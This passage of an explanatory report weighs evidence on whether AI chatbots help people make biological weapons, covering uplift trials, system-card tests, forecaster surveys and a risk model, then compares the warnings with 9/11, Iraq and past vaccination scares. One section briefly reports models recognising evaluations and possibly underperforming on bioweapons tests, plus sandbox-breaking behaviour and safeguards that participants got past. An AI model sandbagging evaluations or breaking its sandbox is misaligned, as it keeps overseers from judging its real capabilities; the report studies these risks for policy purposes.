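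Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They focused on the DNA assembly task, which begins with a choice that a person can make entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 chatbot users had requested the right materials but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench might have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

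The 41% is probably too high for beginners in general, because people who made the right choice at the computer may also have been more careful or talented at the bench. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the claim that the trial proved the importance of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

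*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on people's inexperience for security is risky. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the beginners without AI taught themselves to keep human cells alive. But fewer than 7% of that group completed all three core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and no need to hide, so basic skills may be hard to combine even when beginners can learn them individually.

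Making each step of a long procedure slightly more reliable can greatly raise the chance of completing it. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. Someone who gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the project 11% of the time. At 90% per step, they will complete it 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. If AI advice is improving reliability in this way, several trials could show almost no benefit before one showed a large benefit.

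### Why beginners do so much better on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-based work from the same period, found far more uplift. It gave 57 novices sets of difficult biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI outscored experts without it. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

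The study is weaker than Active Site's in some ways. Ten participants from non-scientific fields answered most of the question sets, alternating between working with and without AI, without random assignment. Some participants already had experience testing AI models. But these flaws are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. Newer AI does not explain it either, because both studies used models from around mid-2025.

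The difference between examinations and laboratory work explains more. An examination states the problem, while a beginner whose cells have died must first work out what to ask. A wrong answer loses a mark in an examination but can ruin weeks of work in a laboratory. Models also do well on examinations without human help. According to Hindustan Times, novices with AI scored 28% on a test of virology troubleshooting, ahead of the experts' 22%, but the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone. The novices evidently got much less from the models than the models could provide.

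That last finding worries some people more than the fourfold uplift. If the human user is limiting the AI's performance, then better instructions, or software that plans the work and generates its own questions, could bring out abilities the models already have. Someone would still have to do the laboratory work, and an exam does not measure whether they could.

### Trained biologists with newer models

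Anthropic has tested more skilled people, biologists with doctorates, and published the results in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Participants in these trials write plans and do no laboratory work.

For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists without weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 kinds of critical failure, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

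| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists who used Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group with only the internet, but the control group had just six members. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt contained two critical failures. Before the trial, Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable.

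Small differences in the table may not mean much. Biologists using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had three days instead of four in which to use their 16 hours. Even a perfect procedure would not guarantee success, because according to Anthropic even experts find this kind of work difficult to carry out.

In a separate exercise for the same card, more than a dozen specialists tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and rated its contribution from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning it saved them meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for insights that few experts in the world could supply. The specialists said the model helped most in the fields they knew least about. One of them noted that it may only have seemed to, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field.

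Anthropic became more concerned in June, when it judged in the card for its next major model, Mythos 5, that the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. This was the company's overall judgement and did not mean that anyone had produced a workable weapon plan.

No randomised laboratory trial using 2026 models seems to have appeared since then, but Anthropic has published two more rounds of tests with biologists. In September, it reported an exercise for Mythos 5.1 in which teams of biologists and skilled AI users worked on protecting crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. Those teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the others', and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The result suggests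 that AI can partly replace narrow expertise for someone who already has a doctorate in biology. The exercise did not measure uplift, because every team had AI.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 has the same limitation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the card's finding that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results are consistent with the model making experts much faster at producing plans, though the plans would probably still fail.

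Mowshowitz agrees that the model has not crossed Anthropic's next danger threshold, but doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a model that does. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 assessment, has urged Anthropic to run larger tests with people and to conduct independent risk assessments. Both suggestions seem reasonable, because groups of 5 to 16 people are too small to detect anything but large changes, and Anthropic is assessing its own product.

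### What a trial leaves out

Several features of these trials make success look easier than it would be for a real attacker. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to explain to a supplier or a colleague what they were doing. They made a harmless virus, whereas an attacker would also have to obtain dangerous material, keep it alive, and release it without getting caught. The researchers had also switched off the chatbots' safety filters, so the trial measured what the models could do without the companies' restrictions.

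Other features of the trial make success look harder than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had 156 hours, spread over 39 sessions, and could not ask another person for help. A determined attacker might work for years. Chatbot users tended to get further than the control group without finishing. Extra time might have helped them more than it would have helped the control group, or they might just have got stuck at a later step.

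Nobody knows how people who want to kill compare with student volunteers. Attackers might persist longer, but they might also be less patient or less stable. Trials also can't measure how many people would want to carry out an attack, which affects the risk as much as what people are able to do.

There is also no published trial of experienced scientists using AI in the lab. This gap is serious because an expert can recognise a chatbot's mistakes and may need help with only one or two steps. In the September tests, Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors while others carried them forward, so a beginner and an expert could get very different results from the same answers.

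Laboratory trials are usually out of date by the time researchers finish them. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people a year. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the experiment ended, and by December the models it tested were well over a year old. Trials of people using chatbots also can't measure what AI could do with laboratory robots. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, places systems that run experiments themselves in its high-risk category because the risk grows as people become less involved.

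The newest models are also harder to assess because they often flag a task as a possible test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this model and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. A model that recognised a bioweapons test might underperform, leading its developers to underestimate how much it could help a user who tricked it. There is no evidence that this has distorted a biology trial. But in the September tests, even versions of Claude without the usual safeguards occasionally refused or performed poorly on sensitive biology questions, so a low score does not always reflect a lack of knowledge.

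### What forecasters make of the results

Even a perfect trial would not give the probability of an epidemic, which also depends on how many people would try to cause one, how many would avoid being stopped, and how far the disease would spread. Researchers usually estimate these factors by asking experts and *superforecasters*, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises what it calls the largest study of expert views on the subject. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 top generalist forecasters, whose answers were similar. The estimated risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists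 at troubleshooting experiments.

The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders would bring the raised risk down from 1.25% to 0.4%. That would remove about nine tenths of the risk AI had added, but nobody has tested whether the two measures would work that well.

These figures include accidents and attacks by states, so the 0.3% is not an estimate of the risk of bioterrorism, let alone AI-enabled bioterrorism.

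It would also be hasty to raise the estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% just because AI has passed the virology test. The experts gave the higher figure for a scenario in which AI reached that level by early 2026. Most of them expected it to take until after 2030, so such rapid progress would have implied that AI was advancing quickly in other ways too. Part of the increase may reflect that wider progress rather than the help a troubleshooting tool gives an attacker.

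A second survey gives some reason to doubt the earlier forecasts, which were about an imagined future. Part of that future had arrived by April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists. Later that year, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the risk in 2028, this time also counting outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. If the earlier forecasts were a reliable guide, the median should have been near 1.5%, but Parry and colleagues report that it was 0.3%. However, the panels were different, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result or may have expected safeguards to work.

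The same survey asked respondents to predict the results of Active Site's trial before anyone knew them.

| Success on all three core tasks | Internet only | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between them are uncertain.

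Of the 77 respondents, 65 answered again after seeing the results. Among them, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change for people who had expected more than five times as many chatbot users to succeed as did.

Respondents may have had good reason to change their estimates only slightly. If much of the risk they estimated came from accidents, states and trained scientists, a trial with beginners would have had no bearing on that part. Someone who attributed 0.2 percentage points to those causes and 0.1 to beginners with AI would lower their total only from 0.3% to 0.2% on learning that chatbots were useless to beginners. Respondents were also forecasting for 2028 and knew that models would improve. The survey does not show whether they reasoned this way or were simply reluctant to change their minds.

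The respondents said in advance how other results would change their estimates. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of chatbot users succeeded and still only 5% of the others, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. For a repeat in 2026, however, the median respondent expected only 7% of chatbot users to succeed. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis suggests that this forecast could be too low.

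Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists in a written test, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Nobody can yet check their estimates of the epidemic risk itself.

### Righetti's model of the lone attacker

Another approach is to divide the risk into parts and estimate each one. Righetti, also a senior author of the Active Site trial, did this for an epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group using an engineered virus. The model leaves out accidents, attacks by states, and agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax.

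Righetti starts with three groups of people and estimates how many in each could make a virus in a laboratory, and how many of those would try in a given year. The second scenario assumes AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack.

| Group | Size | Able to make a virus now | Able with AI coaching | Would try each year, per million able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
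| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 in both scenarios |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

Multiplying across the rows gives about 430,000 people who could make a virus today and 4.3 million who could with AI coaching. The expected number of attempts rises from 0.017 a year (one every 59 years) to 0.19 (about one every five years). Biologists with doctorates account for about half of the expected attempts today but only a tenth with AI coaching, when most would come from science graduates.

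The remaining steps are the same in both scenarios. A third to two thirds of these people, depending on the group, would be caught or stopped. Of the attacks that go ahead, 20% would grow into epidemics, each killing about 2.5 million people. Righetti ran simulations that drew each number from a range of plausible values, so multiplying the central figures only roughly reproduces the results. The simulations gave the yearly risks of 0.15% and about 1%, with overlapping 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%. The average death tolls were 2,000 and 14,000 a year.

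Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers, which gave an increase in risk from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI published the report, and the summary on its website gives that same increase as Righetti's own conclusion, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. It isn't clear whether the summary or the full report is more recent. The difference between them is small compared with the ranges in the full report, where the upper end of the second range is more than 80 times the lower end.

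The higher estimate would apply only if a randomised trial showed that AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if experts judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The Active Site trial found no such increase, although the top of its confidence interval would allow a rise in success from 6.6% to about 17%, just over ten percentage points. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of the first threshold, but nobody has measured how close current models are to it.

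The least certain number is the share of capable people who would try to start an epidemic. Surveys can't be used to find 1 person in 3 million, so Righetti estimated the share from a few past cases and comparisons with other crimes. If that estimate is ten times too high, so is the final risk. The number of capable people is also disputed. Righetti's simulations put it at 89,000 today, after excluding those who would be caught or stopped. Michael Montague, one of the two specialists Olvera consulted about misuse of viral genomes, thought that 40 to 70 Americans could do it unnoticed. Using Montague's number in the model would cut today's risk by a factor of several hundred.

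### Opinion in the form of data

Critics can fairly say that these probabilities are guesses that look more precise than they are. Transformer's reporter wrote that warnings of catastrophe rest on "limited evidence and theoretical problems", and asking more people to interpret the same evidence does not add to it. In the second survey, the median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. Experts can also reach opposite conclusions using similar models, as Righetti notes about work on nuclear terrorism.

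The rough agreement between studies also adds little evidence. The institute's experts thought AI could multiply the risk by five, Righetti's model gives about seven, and the reviewers' numbers give six. But Righetti built the model with data from a forecasting survey, and the institute helped run the review. If people in this small field share a mistaken belief about how often terrorists would attempt an attack, it will affect all three results.

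The usual reply is that people who refuse to estimate the risk still implicitly assume a number. Righetti values the added harm in the AI scenario at about $100 billion a year, for an increase in risk of 0.85 percentage points. On these figures, a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and removes half of the increase would be worth about $50 billion a year. It would break even if the increase were only a fiftieth as large, or about 0.017 percentage points. A government that rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the increase were smaller than that.

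This reply correctly shows that a decision implies a limit on the risk, but not that anyone knows whether the risk is above or below that limit. A government might also reject the safeguard for reasons unrelated to the probability of an attack, for instance because it doubts that the safeguard works or because the safeguard would delay medical research.

The estimates are more useful for locating disagreements than for settling them. Someone who thinks Righetti's result is too high can say which of the six numbers is wrong, and some of those numbers can be measured. A laboratory trial with current models would test one of them for a few million dollars, but the only data on how many people would try come from the few who already have.

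## Past warnings: 11 September 2001 and threats that proved false

Because trials and forecasts leave the risk so uncertain, people also argue from history. Those who want governments to act early can point to 11 September 2001, when al-Qaida hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people after years of warnings. Sceptics can point to Iraq, where American intelligence agencies confidently reported stockpiles of banned weapons that inspectors never found. Either example is misleading if taken alone.

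### What officials knew before the attacks

Intelligence analysts distinguish *strategic warning*, which is warning that a certain kind of attack is coming, from *tactical warning*, which is warning of who will attack, where and when. Before September 2001, the US government had plenty of strategic warning but very little tactical warning.

The fullest account of the warnings before 11 September 2001 is the bipartisan 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. Its chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight* describes a July 1995 intelligence estimate that predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation as vulnerable. Earlier that year, the Philippine authorities had questioned Abdul Hakim Murad about a plot in Manila to bomb airliners. Murad told them that he and his accomplice Ramzi Yousef had also discussed flying a plane into the CIA's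 headquarters.

A separate commission on national security, led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, issued a broader warning in 1999. According to a passage read out at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, it expected that over the next 25 years Americans would "likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers". It was concerned with weapons of mass destruction, not hijacked planes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the same commission said in early 2001 that a direct attack on Americans at home was "likely over the next quarter century" and found that the government had no coherent structure for dealing with one. A 50% chance of an attack over 25 years is a little under 3% a year, so an official could have fully accepted the warning and still expected no attack in 2001.

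Reports of planned attacks multiplied that spring and summer. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* explains that most of them suggested targets abroad and few gave a time, place or method. President George W. Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. On 6 August he received a briefing headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on Osama bin Laden or al-Qaida, and the first about an attack inside the country. The briefing mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, but also said that the FBI had about 70 related investigations under way. Bush told the Commission that he found that number heartening.

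Two FBI offices came closer to the plot. In July an agent in Phoenix wrote a memo suggesting that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, and recommended listing the schools and checking applicants' visas. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks. The agent was worried about bombs on planes, and the Commission doubts that acting on his advice would have uncovered the plot.

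In August the FBI's Minneapolis office investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The local agents wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters thought the agents lacked legal grounds. When a headquarters agent complained that the request was meant to alarm people, a Minneapolis supervisor replied that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The headquarters agent said this was not going to happen. Two days after the attacks, British intelligence learned that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaida training camp. The Commission believes this information would have made the case urgent if it had arrived in August, and that publicity about the arrest might have derailed the plot.

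On 11 September 2026 the CIA declassified 71 items from the president's daily briefings and described the information its analysts had as "sparse, vague, and imperfect". Two of the items were already public, according to CBS News' *CIA declassifies dozens of never-before-seen intelligence reports related to 9/11* (2026). Edelson's *Before 9/11, the warnings were there* (2026) singles out a warning that al-Qaida might fly a plane full of explosives into an American city. The 9/11 Commission had already described that report in 2004. It came from someone who walked into an American consulate in East Asia in 1998, and nobody could corroborate it. Associated Press' *CIA releases declassified files detailing warnings on bin Laden* (2026) likewise concludes that the files do not appear to break new ground on the attacks or on what officials understood.

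The files show that in July 1998 the president's briefers noted bin Laden's interest in chemical and biological attacks. In 1999 they described experiments towards a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material, and in early 2001 they reported his crude attempts to make and deploy biological agents. A president who read all of this had at least as much reason to fear a biological attack as hijacked planes. The reports were right that al-Qaida wanted biological weapons, but its work on them came to nothing.

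### Measures that did not need a date

Stronger cockpit doors protect every flight, so installing them doesn't require tactical warning, as evacuating an embassy on the right day does. The 9/11 Commission lists other measures that a serious look at suicide hijacking could have prompted, such as a longer no-fly list, air marshals on domestic flights, and new instructions for crews.

The 9/11 Commission sets out why the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not taken stronger precautions against hijacking. The FAA considered bombs a greater danger. Nobody had hijacked a plane within the United States for a decade, and no terrorist had hijacked an American airliner anywhere since 1986. The FAA also had to both regulate and promote the airline industry, and the airlines resisted security costs. In 1993, officials had rejected a ban on knives because small blades were hard to detect and more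 false alarms would have lengthened the queues. The agency tended to act decisively only after a disaster or the discovery of a specific plot.

Stronger doors would not have been very expensive. An industry executive quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Government Moving Quickly to Find More Secure Cockpit Doors* (2001) put the price at $50,000 per aircraft, or $300 million for a fleet of 6,000. But FAA rules required doors that allowed quick access in an emergency, and a better door alone probably would not have stopped the hijackers. The 9/11 Commission's *The Four Flights* notes that cockpit keys were widely available and that crews could open the door in some circumstances. Crews were trained to cooperate with hijackers, land, and leave the rest to the authorities. When someone proposed reinforced doors in early 2001, the head of the pilots' union security committee objected that he would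 open even a vault if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

So the door also needed new instructions for the crew. These would have cost almost nothing to print, but a crew that refused to cooperate with an ordinary hijacker might have got passengers killed, because in past hijackings everyone was more likely to survive the longer the hijackers held the plane. The doors also carried a risk. In 2015, after they had become compulsory, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

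The no-fly list is harder to excuse, because officials could have seen that it was too short without foreseeing suicide pilots. It had 12 names, while a State Department list of known and suspected terrorists had about 60,000. Four years before the attacks, a presidential commission had asked the FBI and CIA to supply such lists for screening passengers. Adding every name to the no-fly list would, however, have stopped many innocent travellers.

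### Imagination, noise and hindsight

The 9/11 Commission found that the government had failed in imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and the failure of imagination became the best known. Several officials, however, had considered that planes might be used as weapons. In 1999, FAA analysts included a suicide hijacking among their scenarios but judged it unlikely because the hijackers would have no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, then dropped it, partly because it seemed too unrealistic. In 1998, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, ran an exercise about a small jet full of explosives heading for Washington. He attributed his concern more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence reports.

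According to the 9/11 Commission, the government had no routine way to act on such ideas. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had developed a method for anticipating surprise attacks. Analysts imagine how the enemy might strike, list the signs that would reveal the plan, look for those signs, and strengthen the defences. Nobody applied this method to aircraft used as weapons. If they had, suspects learning to fly large jets would have been an obvious sign to look for, and the reports from Phoenix and Minneapolis might have reached someone watching for it.

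The Commission found an important exception in al-Qaida's efforts to get chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which analysts had regularly studied with these methods. Biological terrorism was therefore one of the threats the government had imagined best, and it still gets plenty of attention in 2026 from AI companies, security services and forecasters. It would be wrong to say that nobody has imagined an AI-enabled biological attack, but the Commission's advice to list signs of an attack and look for them still applies well.

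Too many warnings can be as much of a problem as too few. In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the clues that point to the real attack, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. The Commission quotes her as saying that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. Clarke testified that the government received tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and probably hundreds of thousands. If 10 out of 100,000 warnings concerned the real plot, the chance that a random warning did was 1 in 10,000, similar to the odds for a flagged chatbot account in the earlier example.

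The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome distorts people's judgement of how likely it was. In an experiment published in 1975, students read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group was not told how the war ended, and four other groups were each told that a different one of these outcomes had occurred. On average, students who were not told the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Students gave a Gurkha victory a 21% chance if they were not told the ending and 38% if they were told that the Gurkhas had won. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but the knowledge still influenced their answers.

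He and Ruth Beyth found the same bias in memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of various outcomes. When they were later asked to recall their estimates, most overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Anyone who reads the Phoenix memo today, like the students who knew who had won, will find it clearer than it was at the time. Hindsight bias also affects how people judge false alarms, since knowing that Iraq had no stockpiles makes the belief that it did look less reasonable than it was. The no-fly list is harder to excuse on these grounds, because its shortcomings could be seen without knowing what would happen.

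The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence of an enemy's plans is nearly always ambiguous, leaders interpret it through what they already believe, and every remedy creates problems of its own. If analysts warn on weaker evidence, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders will stop listening. Israel had this problem in 1973. In the spring it called up some reserves, at considerable expense, against an Egyptian attack that did not come. When Egypt and Syria did attack that October, it mobilised too late.

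Betts thought reforms could help only at the margin. Some of the Commission's findings are more hopeful, since it said the established methods for avoiding surprise had hardly been tried. Even if those methods are worth trying, Betts's argument is a good reason to prefer defences that work when warning fails.

### Three warnings that governments acted on

Anyone who argues from 11 September alone leaves out the times when officials took a warning seriously and the threat never appeared. The most damaging case was Iraq. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and that its biological programme was larger than before the 1991 Gulf War. The claim that Iraq was making germs in mobile laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not interviewed. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey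 Group searched the country for more than a year and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no evidence of work on biological weapons after 1996.

The analysts had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had hidden a biological programme until 1995 and Western agencies had underestimated its nuclear work before the Gulf War. But many analysts came to treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles in nearly four months, which should have lowered everyone's confidence that the stockpiles existed, at least somewhat.

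Peter Bergen, a terrorism researcher, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that the invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. He adds that the war helped to create the alliance it was supposed to prevent, by bringing al-Qaida and some of Saddam Hussein's former officials together in a group that set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Bergen traces the decision to invade partly to the shock of the anthrax letters, after which Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit. Cheney's "one percent doctrine" required officials to treat even a slight chance of such an attack as a certainty.

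The 1976 swine flu vaccinations began with better evidence. In February a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Laboratories found it in a few other soldiers, and blood tests later suggested that more than 200 had caught it. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a $135 million plan to vaccinate every American. Vaccination started in October and reached more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population, before officials stopped it in December. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine caused about 400 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can paralyse, or roughly one for every 100,000 people who received it.

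Preparing a vaccine was reasonable, because a new flu virus had spread between people. The government's mistake was to commit in March to vaccinating everyone in the autumn. It could have made the vaccine, stored it, and waited to see whether the virus spread further. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, first supported the plan and later argued for this alternative. In their 1978 review of the affair, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at the start and for not preparing to reconsider. Several months without further spread were strong evidence against an epidemic, because a flu epidemic, unlike a failed attempt to make a toxin, is easy to notice.

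The smallpox vaccination plan of December 2002 was based on much less evidence. Vaccination had eradicated the disease by 1980, but officials feared that hostile states had kept secret samples, and the intelligence estimate gave even odds that smallpox was part of Iraq's bioweapons programme. Bush said he had no information that an attack was imminent, but he ordered the vaccination of about 500,000 military personnel and asked a similar number of health workers to volunteer, with up to 10 million other health and emergency workers to follow.

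The armed forces had vaccinated more than 450,000 people by mid-2003, but fewer than 40,000 civilians volunteered, about 8% of the initial target. The vaccine can have serious side effects, including inflammation of the heart, and Congress did not create a compensation scheme until April 2003. By then the invasion of Iraq was under way, and troops had found no smallpox. The government could easily stop the vaccinations, but it could not reverse the complications some people had already suffered. It also kept its stock of vaccine. A newer smallpox vaccine that it had helped to fund proved useful in 2022 against mpox, a related disease.

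Iraq and smallpox should not count as two independent false alarms, because they depended partly on the same mistaken estimate.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Bergen makes the most direct comparison between 2001 and AI-assisted biology. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark, in the preface to Wohlstetter's book, that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". But he also describes a quarter of a century of exaggerated fears about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. He thinks this time may be different because AI and synthetic biology could remove the barriers that made earlier groups fail.

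| | Al-Qaida before September 2001 | AI and biological weapons in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A known organisation that had publicly declared its aims | Nobody publicly known with both the intent and the ability |
| Record | Bombed two US embassies in 1998 and a US warship in 2000 | No known attack that AI made possible |
| Method | Hijackings and suicide bombings were both familiar | No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic with a virus |
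| Tactical clues | Suspects under investigation, one under arrest | Ambiguous chatbot conversations and a disputed ricin case |

The most important difference is that warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons involve no known attacker. In 2001 nobody doubted that al-Qaida would strike again, but officials misjudged how large the next attack would be. In a note written a week before the attacks, Clarke described one school of thought as seeing the group as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. Even Clarke imagined hundreds of deaths, not thousands. With AI, people disagree about whether anyone capable of an attack will attempt one. So a warning about a group that has already killed people deserves more belief than a warning about a person who may not exist.

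The same difference makes tactical warning less likely. In the summer of 2001, American agencies watched al-Qaida's members, questioned its prisoners and asked allies to break up its cells. They can't watch or question a disgruntled virologist whom nobody suspects. If a capable attacker does exist, agencies would have to rely more than they did in 2001 on defences that work against anyone.

The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 3* reports that, to the investigators' knowledge, terrorists had never before piloted a commercial jetliner in an attack. Al-Qaida acquired the skill by sending members to ordinary American flying schools, and one hijacker on each plane had a pilot's certificate. The hijackers had instructors and simulators and practised until they could fly, whereas a chatbot, which someone worried about AI might compare to a flying school, mostly supplies advice. Such advice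 made no significant difference to the beginners in Active Site's 2025 trial.

Bergen's evidence on AI itself gives more reason for concern. He cites a test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism in which 15 of 27 AI models gave information about weapons of mass destruction that went beyond what was publicly available. He also cites interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives after Islamic State members had trained them in person. None of their work involved weapons of mass destruction. But the interviews show that terrorist groups do adopt AI, which makes them less likely to ignore it if it became useful for making biological weapons.

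His history of terrorism is more favourable to the sceptics. The gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016 had no training from a terrorist group and killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters, which the FBI attributes to a leading weapons researcher. The hijackers of 2001 carried short knives. Their attack, which surprised the government, used simple tools in a new way, while the exotic weapons that government analysts were studying never worked. This fits the argument, made by practitioners Olvera interviewed, that attackers choose whatever is cheap and reliable.

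Bergen takes the present warnings seriously partly because they come from the heads of AI companies rather than politicians. This is a weak reason, because the companies have a stake in how dangerous their products seem. The people who raised the alarm in 2002 also had information that outsiders lacked.

Sceptics have mostly criticised the warnings themselves, not the comparison with 2001. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni complains of endless articles about loners brewing a pandemic in the garage with equipment from Amazon, and says their writers love to listen to their own "doomsaying voice". After reading many accounts of inadequate AI output, he doubts that AI tools will be the source of a new biological weapon. Repeated alarms can wear out an audience, as Betts feared. But al-Qaida's threats had also become repetitive by August 2001, so the number of warnings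 is poor evidence for or against a threat.

### What a fair sample supports

A researcher who wanted to know how often such warnings come true would need a list of all of them, including the forgotten ones, because the famous cases are a biased sample. Suppose governments received 200 serious strategic warnings over some period and 10 came true. If historians wrote books about 8 of those 10 but only 4 of the 190 false alarms, someone who read the books would conclude that two in three warnings come true, when the real figure is 1 in 20. Nobody seems to have compiled the full list, and people would disagree about what belongs on it. For example, the Hart-Rudman commission was right about an attack on American soil but wrong about the weapon, so its warning could count as either correct or false.

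Warnings that worked are also easy to overlook. In the winter of 1999–2000, when the US government was on alert for attacks around the millennium, a customs inspector's questioning led to the arrest of a man who apparently planned to bomb Los Angeles airport. Few people remember the case, because the bombing never happened.

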